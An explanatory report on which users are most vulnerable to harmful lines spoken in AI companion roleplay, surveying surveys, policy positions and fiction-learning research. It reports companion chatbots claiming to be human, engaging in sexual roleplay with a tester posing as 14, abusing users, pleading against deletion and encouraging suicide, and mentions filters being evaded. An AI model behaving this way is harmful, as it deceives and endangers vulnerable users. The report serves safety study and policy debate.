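# Which users are most vulnerable to harmful statements made inside AI roleplay

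## What an AI says in character and how it can harm

Companion AI means chatbots designed or used mainly for company, friendship, romance or play, rather than for tasks such as homework or coding. Character.AI, Replika and the Chinese service XiaoIce each have millions of active users (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, 2025). A general assistant such as ChatGPT is also companion AI for someone who uses it mostly for company.

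People often use these products for AI roleplay, in which the chatbot speaks as a character and the user plays along. The character may be a detective, a boyfriend or somebody from a television series. It may also insult the user, swear love, claim to be human or invite the user to die. People disagree about who needs protection from such statements. They usually name children, adolescents, autistic people and people with depression, because these groups are thought to take pretend speech differently from everyone else. Whether they do is a question for research, and the answer differs by group.

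In an invented example, a user plays a deckhand on a pirate ship and the chatbot plays the captain. When the deckhand lets a rope slip and the mainsail comes down, the captain says, "Nobody would miss you." This is a good line for a pirate. Ten minutes later, the user types that the game is over and mentions a bad week at school. When the user asks whether anyone there would care if they stopped turning up, the chatbot repeats the line.

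The words, software and screen are the same in both cases. The captain's line is an in-character statement, a sentence the chatbot says as its character, and it is about a deckhand who doesn't exist. The later reply is about a real person's life, and almost anybody would call it cruel. Many real conversations fall between the two. If the user had given the deckhand their own name, or had brought up school while the captain was still talking, it would be hard to say whether the line was about the character or about them.

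### How a character is made

A character starts as a persona written in plain text, which gives a name, a history, a temper and perhaps a few sample lines. A company may write it, but Character.AI users also create characters themselves, according to Michael Robb, who co-wrote a large American survey on AI companions. The product puts the persona before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and feeds the whole text to a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of writing how to produce a plausible continuation. The model produces the character's next line. When the user replies, the product sends everything through the model again with the new lines added.

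A character's memory is mostly the text of the conversation so far. A model can take in only so much text at once, so many products also store notes from earlier conversations, such as the user's name or last week's quarrel, and add them to later ones. The model stays in role partly because of the persona, partly because developers train models to follow instructions of this kind, and partly because it continues the pattern of the conversation. If a captain has been vicious for forty lines, the model will probably make him vicious in the next one.

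The model produced the line "Nobody would miss you" because it fitted what came before: someone had described the captain as harsh, and the user had written that the rope slipped. No person wrote the line, which is one of several differences between roleplay and a novel. A cruel sentence in a novel has a named author, who presumably had a reason for it, and it is the same for every reader. A roleplay character addresses one particular user, answers what that user has just typed, and may bring it up again days later.

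Reading a novel also demands less of a person than roleplay does. *Pretensive Shared Reality* (Kapitany, Hampejs and Goldstein, 2022) describes roleplay as a bounded fictional world that several people share, explore and add to together. It excludes novel-reading because a reader, unlike a player, does not have to act in keeping with the story. Its main example is Dungeons & Dragons, in which friends speak for invented heroes while one of them, the game master, narrates, voices the minor characters and referees. In AI roleplay the chatbot narrates and voices the other characters, but there is no referee beyond any automatic filters the company runs, and no other person is there to notice if the player goes quiet.

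Developers also have reasons to make the character convincing. Knox and colleagues propose that one cause of harm is "designing for believability", by which they mean building a companion so that users suspend disbelief that it has emotions and desires.

### The pretence frame

When the captain's line is acceptable, it is because of a pretence frame, the shared understanding that what someone says is part of a game or story and nobody is asserting it as true.

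The cognitive science paper *Taking the unreal seriously* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) defines fictional information as information that a person believes to be decoupled from the real world. This means that nobody intends it to be checked against reality, so it doesn't matter whether it is true. Fiction therefore differs from lying, because a liar wants people to believe the lie. The definition matters for companion AI because it depends on what the person believes. The same sentence can be fictional information for one user and plain information for another, and the wording doesn't determine which.

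Somebody who asserts something takes on an obligation. García-Carpintero (2015), in *Contexts as Shared Commitments*, gives the example of a clerk in an information booth who tells a traveller that the plane will arrive on time. If she could not have known that, the traveller may fairly complain, whatever she was thinking when she spoke. One well-known version of the rule, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is that people must assert only what they know. Makers of fiction have no such duty. On a common philosophical view, they invite an audience to imagine something, and the audience can accept or decline. García-Carpintero argues that the background to any conversation consists of commitments the parties share, only some of which are beliefs, and he uses the interpretation of fiction as one of his examples.

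This approach suits chatbots rather well. The clerk's duty did not depend on her inner state, and we likewise don't have to decide whether software has intentions before asking whether a line came across to the user as an assertion or an invitation to imagine.

The word "shared" is harder to apply to AI roleplay. Around a table, each player can see that the others are playing and can stop the game to check. A language model will usually continue a story for as long as the text looks like one, and if a worried user asks a character "are you real?", an in-character reply fits the story. The user is left mostly alone to remember that the story is fiction, helped by whatever labels and reminders the product shows. Many users also play themselves rather than a separate character. Although Gander and colleagues observe that fictional information often makes no reference to the self, an insult from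 a companion character usually refers to the user.

### Three routes to harm

Some people seek out a frightening pirate character and enjoy him, so a nasty line is not harmful in itself. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful when it leaves its user, or other people, worse off overall than they would have been either with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison makes the test demanding. A companion might leave a lonely person better off than having none and still count as harmful, if a better design would have left them better off still.

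A line spoken in character can harm a user in three ways. First, the user may believe it. For example, a character says she is a real woman typing from an office, and a user who began by playing along comes to believe her. According to Gander and colleagues, people sometimes mistake fiction for fact when they first hear it and sometimes only later, when they recall it. They mention the worry that jurors get their picture of the American justice system from television drama. Telling users that something is fiction protects them less than one might expect, because warnings do not stop people from learning errors from stories.

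A line can also hurt somebody who doesn't believe it. Psychologists have a name for the barrier that is supposed to prevent this, "cognitive quarantine", the idea that what happens in a pretend world stays there. Kapitany and colleagues think the quarantine leaks where feelings are concerned. When a player's hero dies in Dungeons & Dragons, nothing in the real world has died and the player knows it, but the grief may be authentic. Roleplayers call this "bleed", and it runs in both directions: a player's own fear of spiders can also creep into how the hero behaves. Something similar happens with companion AI. Knox and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post from around 2022 in which a Replika user begins by stating that the companion is a program, and then describes real distress at what would become of her if they could no longer log in. (The same user goes on to say that "to me she's real", so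 belief and feeling are not always easy to pull apart.)

Finally, the user may act on what the character says. Some companions describe themselves as hurt or afraid when a user talks of deleting them, and Replika users have often reported feeling compelled to look after their companion's needs. If a character begs and the user keeps paying for an account they meant to close, the user has acted on an in-character statement, even if they felt guilty without believing it. The most serious cases are suicides in which, according to Knox and colleagues, intense relationships with AI companions allegedly played a part, some of which have led to lawsuits. Knox and colleagues call the causal links in their own framework hypotheses.

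These routes to harm call for different remedies. A banner reminding the user that the character is not a person addresses what the user believes, but it has no obvious effect on an insult that hurts regardless of belief.

All three can produce carry-over, meaning a belief, feeling or intention that begins inside the roleplay and persists outside it. Carry-over is often harmless and is sometimes the purpose of the roleplay. Roughly two in five American teenagers who had used AI companions had applied skills they practised there to their real lives, according to the California School Boards Association's summary, *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

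### Exposure, sensitivity and support

A user can be vulnerable in at least three ways: they often meet harmful statements (exposure), such statements affect them strongly (sensitivity), or they have little help afterwards (lack of support). One teenager who plays every night may meet many cruel lines and shrug them off, while another meets one, takes it badly, and tells an older sister about it the same evening. Calling both vulnerable, or neither, obscures what a safeguard would have to do for each.

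Surveys are most informative about exposure to AI chatbots, which begins early in the United States. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, and the share rose from 36% at age 9 to 55% at 11 and 73% at 13. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and media. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a survey of 1,204 children in March, put chatbot use among 9- to 12-year-olds higher, at 58%. The difference is probably due more to wording than to a real decline, since the October survey seems to have asked about free time. Neither figure measures roleplay, because both include children who may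 have asked a chatbot only a single factual question.

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend on how researchers define it. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and reported in November 2026 that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) adds that almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles who had one. Of all the American 13- to 17-year-olds in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 72% had used AI companions, 52% used them at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily, according to CSBA. But that survey counted chatting about one's day as well as roleplay with fictional characters. Imagining the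 Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models.

None of these figures counts roleplay separately, so they don't show how common it is among young people. Chatbot use in general also varies by country. The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) compared teenagers in the United States, France and Brazil and found that the Brazilians used chatbots most often and the French were the most sceptical.

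It is less clear how often young people encounter something harmful. Of the 823 chatbot users in Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% said that a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone their age, and 8% said this had happened more than once. Among teenage users of AI companions in 2025, a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done. Neither question distinguished between what a chatbot said in character and what it said otherwise.

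In the same March survey, only 33% of the children who had met something inappropriate told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, while 53% did not and the rest preferred not to say. Children who are more exposed may also have less support. Most children would take a personal problem to a person first, and just 5% would choose a chatbot, but this rose to 14% among children who often feel lonely, compared with 3% among those who hardly ever or never do. Gault reports a similar pattern in the Gallup study, where people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, though the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to the AI use, the AI use led to loneliness, or something else caused both. A lonely child could therefore come to more harm than a classmate without being more sensitive to any given statement, by hearing more of them and having fewer people to tell.

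Most claims about vulnerable groups are about sensitivity, which a usage survey can't measure. Measuring it takes studies of how people understand and react to what a character says, and few of those studies involve AI roleplay. The evidence therefore needs grading by how closely it resembles AI roleplay. Direct evidence comes from studies of AI roleplay. Near evidence comes from studies of other chatbots or of voice assistants such as Alexa, which answer their users but don't play a part. Distant evidence comes from studies of stories, play and film.

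The grade measures how closely the situation studied resembles AI roleplay, not how good the study is. A careful experiment on how children understand a film is distant evidence, while interviews with a dozen Replika users may be direct but rather weak. Closeness matters because a finding applies to AI roleplay only to the extent that the two situations are alike. A film does not use the viewer's name or remember last week, so how well a child copes with a film villain is weaker evidence than it seems of how they would cope with the captain. Tabletop players' grief for a dead hero is also distant evidence, but it is closer than the film because those players get an answer when they speak.

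## Four views on who needs protection

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data. Cyprus Mail's *Italy bans US based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023) quotes the regulator's worry that an app that intervenes in a user's mood could increase the risks for people "still in a developmental stage or in a state of emotional fragility". A developmental stage lasts for years, and a date of birth is roughly enough to establish it, but emotional fragility can come and go within a week, at any age.

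Since then, people have argued for four main policies. The first would keep certain groups, especially minors, away from companion AI. The second would have the product respond to signs of distress in any user. The third would hold every product to the same standard, whoever uses it. The fourth would let people choose their own fiction. Many organisations combine these policies, but each is supported by different reasons and needs different evidence.

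### Keeping certain groups away

Common Sense Media and Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school, make the fullest case for an age limit. In April 2025 they released tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products, and Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced the conclusion that nobody under 18 should use these products. James Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Why AI companions are not kids friends* that they are "not safe for kids. Period."

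For Common Sense Media's report on Character.AI, *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), investigators opened accounts modelled on teenagers, some as young as 14, and on adults. Such testers are simulated users, meaning adults or language models that play members of a group in a safety test. The investigators took their categories from a published list of harms in relationships between people and AI, including verbal abuse, manipulation, sexual misconduct and encouragement of self-harm, and tried to get characters to produce each one.

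The testers mostly succeeded. When an account modelled on a 14-year-old asked a character whether it ever dreamed about the user, it said it did, quite often, and it agreed when the user suggested they might be soulmates. A character playing a tester's boyfriend was kind when the tester worried about being fat, but much later it brought the subject up again dismissively in a conversation about attractiveness. When testers asked for brutal honesty with swearing, almost every character abused them. After one tester described hearing voices and not eating, the character was enthusiastic about a camping trip away from other people. In voice mode, some characters took part in sexual roleplay with a tester who had given an age of 14, although the text version had mostly refused. Obvious mentions of self-harm generally brought up a suicide hotline or another suitable reply, but subtler mentions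 could get past the filters.

Every test account also had several conversations in which a character claimed to be real, have feelings or do human things. Characters also said many times that they were not human, so a user could hear both claims. Each chat had a reminder at the bottom to treat everything as fiction, but the testers stopped noticing it.

Common Sense Media gives a different reason for concern at each age. Young children may confuse fantasy with reality, tweens may form one-sided attachments, and teenagers may use companions to avoid the hard parts of real relationships. It concedes that roleplay can encourage creativity, and that a companion can be a safe place for subjects a teenager isn't ready to raise with anyone else. But it argues that "you can't separate the good from the bad", because the character that helps with a poem will also discuss almost any other subject with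 the same user.

Teenagers may be hurt by a line in a roleplay, or act on it, without believing it. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who founded Brainstorm, says in Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* that "they know the companions are fantasy". She worries that the companions feel like friends even so, because teenagers' prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in impulse control and emotional regulation, is still developing.

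Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, gave the US Senate a related reason in September 2025. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) argues that adolescents naturally need validation from their peers and that companions exploit this need with unlimited praise. It adds that brains do not fully mature until the mid-twenties. If that is the reason for the rule, a cutoff of 18 seems too low. The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, takes the reasoning further. *Tech Companies and Policymakers Must Safeguard Youth Mental Health in AI Technologies* calls for a ban on companions for minors except under strict clinical supervision, and *Why Your Teen Shouldn’t Be Using AI Companions* strongly recommends that young adults over 18 avoid them as well.

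The tests are direct evidence about exposure, because they show what Character.AI would say to an account that looked like a teenager's in early 2025. They are much weaker evidence about sensitivity. Adults typed the messages, so nobody observed how a 14-year-old took the line about dreaming, and the claims about adolescents come from general research on development. The tests also produced a list of bad replies, some of which the testers had requested, which doesn't show how often a teenager who isn't looking for trouble would meet one. Torney told Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators ban companion chatbots for kids* that developers complain safety testers have to work hard to find loopholes, but his team found it "all too easy" to get round the guardrails. That is a fair reply about difficulty, but it doesn't show how often teenagers would get bad replies in ordinary use.

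Even so, the age limit has succeeded politically. According to Robb, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits. Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* reports that more than 80 organisations, from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the consumer group Public Citizen, have asked Meta to stop offering chatbots to under-18s.

A less common version of this view sorts people by diagnosis. Common Sense Media warns that companions might worsen depression, anxiety disorders, ADHD and bipolar disorder, and might trigger psychosis in people prone to it. The suggested mechanism for depression is that a companion's endless attention feeds rumination, the habit of going over the same painful thoughts. The report does not propose barring adults with these conditions from using companions. Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry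 at Duke University, and his co-author Ramos come closer to proposing a bar. *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), their article in Psychiatric Times, argues that chatbots "should be contraindicated for suicidal patients", meaning that doctors should consider them unsafe for these patients. Frances and Ramos also want screening questionnaires to help filter out the people most vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with everything.

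Frances and Ramos searched academic databases and the press for reports of harm and collected cases involving about 30 chatbots. These cases can show that harm occurs, but not that it is more common in one group than another, because the collection has no figures for people who used the same products without harm. Frances and Ramos's list of people to screen out mixes clinical conditions with fanaticism, social isolation and belief in conspiracy theories. Neither they nor Common Sense Media names autistic people among those at special risk.

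### What parents and experts thought of real conversations

Some adults who know teenagers well do not want a ban. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 American parents and people with a background in developmental psychology. Each read excerpts from Character.AI conversations donated by 11 users aged 13 to 21, then explained what seemed harmful or useful.

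Romantic roleplay divided the interviewees most. Twelve of them, including seven experts, accepted it for minors under certain conditions, comparing it to fanfiction, teen romance novels and playing with dolls. They thought forbidding it was unrealistic and saw some value in rehearsing a conversation that would be mortifying with a classmate. Nearly everyone ruled out sexually explicit material for all minors. Crushes and flirting seemed acceptable from about 12 or 13, but even those who accepted romance disagreed about kissing, which some would allow from around 14 and others not until 18.

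The conditions went well beyond age. An adult character romancing a teenager alarmed almost all interviewees, because it could make a predatory relationship look normal. They also worried more about a character that turned a light conversation sexual without prompting than about one that followed the user's story. One parent objected to a character that told a young user not to tell anyone.

Six interviewees, four of them parents, thought romantic or emotionally intimate roleplay was unacceptable for anyone under 18. One argument was that a partner who always has the perfect reply gives no practice in disagreeing with someone and making up. Another was that a private, intense exchange with a "safe" character might make the same exchange with a real adult online seem safe.

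Yu and colleagues' findings about how people judge risk may matter more than the vote. Parents tended to react to a single event, rating a whole conversation high-risk because of one mention of suicide or one flirtatious line. Experts looked for repetition, such as a user who repeatedly returned to self-harm or came to depend on the character. The two groups therefore wanted different safeguards. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, while experts would mostly notify parents only in a crisis, partly because teenagers who know someone is watching will stop confiding.

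Several interviewees also disliked blunt refusals. One suggested that a character in a bedroom scene should remember his honour, button his shirt and leave, which sets a limit without breaking the story. The study is small and records opinions about excerpts rather than effects on the young people who wrote them. It does show that people trained in child development can agree about the dangers of companion AI and still disagree on an age limit.

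### Responding to the user's state

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), mostly philosophers and computer scientists at universities in Shanghai, argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the pattern of a conversation may matter more than the user's age or diagnosis. They propose that safeguards should respond to a "vulnerability situation", a combination of the user's condition, the topic of conversation, the direction of the relationship and how the product works. A recently bereaved man who talks every night to an AI companion that remembers everything may be in such a situation, but may no longer be in one six months later.

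Xu and colleagues object to protecting groups for three reasons. First, a list of vulnerable groups never ends, and its entries overlap. They imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which group's rules should apply. Second, a list treats vulnerability as permanent, although someone who is doing well in January may lose a job or a marriage by March. Third, a label can do harm by stigmatising people and giving others an excuse to override what they say they need. They draw on the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who argued in 2009 that vulnerability comes in "layers, not labels", meaning that a person is vulnerable to something in particular, under particular conditions, and those conditions change.

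Companies have some reason to take this seriously, since their heaviest users may be vulnerable. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026) describes a Harvard case study reporting that Replika's own research found its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems including bipolar disorder, autism, terminal illness, divorce and job loss. Listing autism as a struggle is the case study's choice. A screening form might ask about diagnoses, but it would miss a divorce that happened after the user filled it in.

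*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, offers one possible way to assess a user's state. Its scale rates how far the user's capacity for independent judgement is compromised at the time. The lowest rating applies to someone who is still a little anxious on motorways three years after a crash, someone who has managed diabetes for 15 years, and an introvert who is content alone. By the same logic, a person with well-managed depression might rate as less vulnerable than a person with no diagnosis in the week after a break-up.

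The conversation itself can also change the user's state. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) argues that companion chatbots make users more vulnerable from one turn to the next, because rumination increases distress and repeated agreement strengthens a belief. It therefore classifies each user message together with the reply. This is a reason to prefer an adaptive safeguard, which changes with what the user says or does during use, to a check before use begins. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study that followed roleplay users over time, points out that current protections mostly control access and time spent instead.

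Roleplay makes a user's mental state unusually hard to judge. Xu and colleagues see an advantage in relying on what users say and do, because a system then doesn't need to know anyone's diagnosis. But a user playing a soldier after a massacre will write hopeless lines because the scene calls for them. A safeguard that treats those lines as the user's own feelings will keep interrupting the story, but ignoring everything the character says would miss a user who is expressing real hopelessness through the character. Xu and colleagues offer a detailed ethical framework, not a tested system, and they do not show that software can tell these two users apart.

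Monitoring for distress also raises an objection of principle, because a company has to search some of its customers' most private writing. The Jed Foundation says companies must not collect or infer sensitive emotional data, "especially for commercial gain", and a companion company could clearly profit from knowing when a customer is lonely. Xu and colleagues reply that a system should infer only what it needs for the next response and should let each assessment expire.

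They also concede that the main danger to children may be thousands of ordinary conversations that teach them what to expect of a relationship. No single conversation contains a warning sign, so an adaptive safeguard has nothing to detect. Age must therefore raise the level of protection from the start, even if it doesn't decide what happens afterwards. On the other side, the Jed Foundation wants the ban for minors but says that age alone "is not a reliable marker of readiness". The two camps are closer than they appear, and much of their disagreement is about whether belonging to a group should decide how much protection a user gets or be only one factor.

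### One standard for everyone

Al Nowatzki, a podcast host, was 46 and had no mental health condition when he began experimenting with Nomi. His AI companion, Erin, suggested methods of suicide and encouraged him. Vasan describes the case in the Stanford University interview and says Nowatzki was disturbed by how explicit the replies were. An age limit would not have kept him out, and a safeguard that looks for distress might have found none. Some critics conclude that no companion should say such things to anyone.

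This argument attributes the harm to a fault in the companion rather than to unusual sensitivity in the user. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen calls AI companions "unsafe and defective, especially for children and adolescents". He attributes the fault partly to the design, which he considers inherently deceptive, and partly to a business that earns more the longer users stay. But he still considers young people more at risk than other users, and the model state law at the end of his report is about protecting children.

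Product tests give the argument some support. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared several companion apps and general assistants in conversations with users at different stages of a suicidal crisis. The companion apps fell into the most harmful group, along with the general assistant Grok 4.3, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did substantially less harm. The study calls the harm from companion apps "structural and crisis-agnostic", which suggests that the product is what needs fixing. The gap between products also suggests that safer products are technically possible, though a general assistant may do well partly because it is less willing to stay in character. However, the companion apps actively encouraged harmful action much more often when the user had moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, which fits the state view better.

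A single standard also avoids the need to sort users. An autistic adult would not have to disclose a diagnosis to get a clear answer, and a 15-year-old who had lied about their age would still have the protection. Accessibility research has long taken this approach. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), a study of people who build human-like AI, cites a review recommending that chatbots use straightforward, literal language so that more people can use them. That is good advice for a bank's chatbot, but it would remove most of what makes the pirate captain a character. It might work better for what the chatbot says out of character, so that a user who steps out of the story and asks a sincere question gets a plain answer.

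It is hard to decide what the standard forbids. A rule against the words "Nobody would miss you" would block both the captain's line to the deckhand and the reply about the user's real life. A rule against saying this about the user's real life would block only the reply, but the software would have to tell the two apart. Some statements need less interpretation, such as a companion encouraging a user to kill themselves or insisting that it is human when someone sincerely asks. Neither is easy to defend as storytelling, though deciding whether the question is sincere still takes judgement.

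Xu and colleagues also argue against uniform rules. They point out that harm often builds up over months of individually harmless replies, that some isolated people get real comfort from warm replies, and that users who lose a companion on a regulated platform may move to models with no safeguards at all. But they mainly object to blanket refusals to discuss sensitive subjects and to the removal of all empathy. A short list of forbidden statements would preserve most of that comfort, but it would not prevent the gradual harms, so it can be at most a minimum safeguard. Their objection about users switching models applies equally to age limits, and they give no figures to support it.

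### Fiction and the freedom to choose it

One argument against restriction is that people enjoy dark stories. Someone who chooses a cruel captain wants him to be cruel, and the captain spoils the story if he breaks character to ask about the user's feelings. Horror and tragedy would be worse without hostile or hopeless lines. On this view, the user is a competent adult, or a teenager learning to be one, who knows the difference between a game and a threat.

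Users made this argument when Replika removed erotic roleplay. The title of one study of the reaction on Reddit, cited by Common Sense Media, compares the change to Grand Theft Auto removing guns or cars. Companies, which have money at stake, make the same argument. When Nowatzki reported what Erin had said, Nomi's makers declined to add stricter controls and cited concerns about censorship.

Character.AI made the free-speech argument in a federal court in Florida, where the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide was suing it. The company asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment's protection of speech. It stressed the public's right to receive speech and compared its characters' words to songs and games that earlier plaintiffs had blamed for suicides. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its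 users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that a language model's output is speech. The comparison with songs is weak in that a song doesn't reply to the listener. Still, courts have generally refused to judge a work by its effect on the most fragile member of the audience, which supports the company's argument.

There is evidence that restrictions hurt people. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people in close relationships with AI companions, mostly on general assistants such as ChatGPT. They analysed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found companies' changes, such as new guardrails and the withdrawal of old models, more disruptive than what their friends, their online communities or the public thought about them. Many had found ways to restore a companion after an update by rewriting its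 instructions or moving it to another company's model.

Restrictions can hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examined 30 events in which an AI companion changed or closed, and rated user vulnerability as high in nine of them. Some of the nine were interventions aimed at younger users, including those by Character.AI and Meta AI. Another was the closure of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Losing it caused emotional distress. The restrictions may still have been right, since ending a harmful attachment may be worth the hurt it causes. But a sudden ban does some harm, and the children who were most attached may be hurt most.

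AI companions may also have benefits that could be lost. Claypool, who doubts the products overall, cites a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, in which 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The students reported this themselves, and the survey had no comparison group. Most teenagers who use companions seem to keep them in proportion. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* acknowledges that 80% of these teenagers spend more time with real friends than with companions.

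The weakest part of the case is the claim that users know they are playing. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study provide good evidence of the downsides of guardrails, but their accounts offer little support for this claim. They disagreed about how much agency and selfhood their companions had, and the communities preferred the researchers not to call them "users", because the word seemed to belittle their relationships. Many would not call what they do a game. Most interviewees were also adults aged 35 or over, or close to it, so the study is weak evidence about a 15-year-old's freedom to choose a story.

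### The questions that divide them

Much of the dispute is about whether knowing that a roleplay is fiction protects users. The argument for free choice depends on this being true for at least most adults. If that knowledge keeps users from believing a harmful line but doesn't stop the line from hurting them, the argument is weaker for users of every age. Vasan's argument about teenagers already assumes that a line can hurt someone who knows it is fiction, but she doesn't show that 15-year-olds are more prone to this than 35-year-olds.

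An age limit or a diagnostic screen needs that extra step, because membership of the group has to predict harm well enough to justify restricting everyone in it. Showing that some teenagers, or some people with depression, come to harm isn't enough, since some people outside those groups do too. Common Sense Media reports that 13- and 14-year-olds are significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a companion's advice. That is a difference within adolescence, and it concerns advice, which a user may take from a character without believing anything else in the story. If sensitivity varies far more among 15-year-olds than it does between the average 15-year-old and the average adult, age is a poor predictor of it. An age limit might still be worth using where the possible harm is a death.

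A real difference in vulnerability is of little use unless a company can detect it fairly. When Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, the product relied on users to state their own age, and Common Sense Media called for stronger age assurance (any method of checking or estimating a user's age). Stronger checks also place more demands on every adult. Inferring a user's emotional state requires no identity document, but it requires continuous monitoring of private conversations, and its mistakes affect both people who are sad and people who are only writing sad stories.

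Finally, it is unclear how much of this testing can settle. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated users, which can show that a character will tell a 14-year-old's account that it dreams about the user, and can be used to compare products, but can't show how a real 14-year-old would respond. The case for a single standard for everyone depends least on how real users respond, because a company can test whether its product encourages suicide without knowing who is using it. The other three positions make claims about users that only studies of real people can test.

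## Does knowing it is fiction protect adults?

Adults don't fully separate fact from fiction, though claims that children or autistic people take pretend speech differently usually assume they do. For more than thirty years, psychologists have hidden false facts in short stories and found that readers who know a story is invented still repeat some of the false facts. This is only indirect evidence about AI roleplay, because a story can't respond to its reader. But the experiments are well controlled, and they provide a baseline for every other group.

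### False facts in invented stories

In a typical experiment, participants read a story in which a character says he wants to cross the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean. Others read the same story with the correct ocean, the Pacific, or with no ocean named. Each story contains about a dozen facts like this, and the researchers rotate the three versions so that every fact appears equally often in each. After reading, participants spend a few minutes on a task such as putting digits in order, so that the story is no longer fresh in their minds. They then take a general knowledge test that includes a question about the largest ocean, with instructions to leave a question blank if they don't know the answer. Some people would answer "the Atlantic" even without reading the false statement, and the researchers use the version that names no ocean to measure how many.

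In one study, 72 undergraduates read stories that contained wrong answers to questions on a later test. They gave these wrong answers 37% of the time after reading them, and 5% of the time when the stories left them out. Their correct answers fell from 31% to 21%, so the stories led some readers to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

*Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three of the early experiments. Reading the stories more than once increased the effect. Participants knew they were using the stories to answer the questions, but reading also made them more likely to believe they had known the facts before the experiment. This happened even with wrong answers that people rarely give unless they have read the story. A reader can apparently remember that the story mentioned the Atlantic and still feel that it only confirmed what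 they already knew.

Knowing the right answer beforehand doesn't help much either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), participants took a knowledge test before reading the stories. The stories misled them as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't, even when they had answered correctly with the highest confidence.

Adults seem to know that a story is fiction without using that knowledge to check each sentence in it. A reader who writes "Atlantic" on the test knows that the sailor is invented, but has still taken a claim about the real world from the story. This is often sensible, because novelists usually get geography right.

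### Why warnings do so little

*Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) tested whether warnings and closer checking protect readers from errors in stories. In the first of three experiments, warning students that the stories contained errors did not reduce their reliance on them. The second experiment warned everyone and used stories written at either a 6th-grade or a 12th-grade reading level, since easier text might leave readers more attention for spotting mistakes. The easier text made no difference. In the third, students had to press a key each time they noticed an error. This reduced the number of errors they repeated but did not eliminate them. According to a summary by Dreyer (2013) in *Research Bulletin*, 5% of the errors that readers had caught while reading still appeared as answers on the test.

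In a follow-up experiment, researchers slowed the stories down to give people longer to notice mistakes, but people repeated more of them. Marking every sentence as right or wrong helped again. Marsh and Fazio conclude that readers don't check fiction on their own but can do so if something reminds them each time.

These results are discouraging for the labels companies put on companion AI. Character.AI's in-chat reminder, which Common Sense Media's testers stopped noticing, resembles the warning in the first experiment. Based on the third experiment, a reminder after every message would probably work better, but few users would tolerate that in a game.

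### What is left after two weeks

People tend to forget where they learned something sooner than they forget the thing itself. Even when they could recall the source, they often don't try unless something prompts them to. *Believing Things That Are Not True* (Marsh and Yang, 2017) describes an experiment in which students suggested improvements to their university and came back a week later. They rarely claimed someone else's idea when asked who had thought of each one, but they plagiarised far more when asked for new ideas.

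Fiction might become more persuasive with time if readers forget that a claim came from a story sooner than they forget the claim itself. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested this on 81 adults in Cologne with an average age of 27. Most of them read a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters make 16 claims about the real world. Half of the claims were false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The rest of the participants read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their agreement with the claims on a 9-point scale straight away, and the other half did so about two weeks later. Compared with readers of the unrelated story, readers of the kidnapping story had shifted 0.34 points towards the false claims when tested immediately and 0.61 points when tested later. They also seemed less sure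 of their opinions immediately after reading a false claim, but after two weeks they were about as sure as the comparison group.

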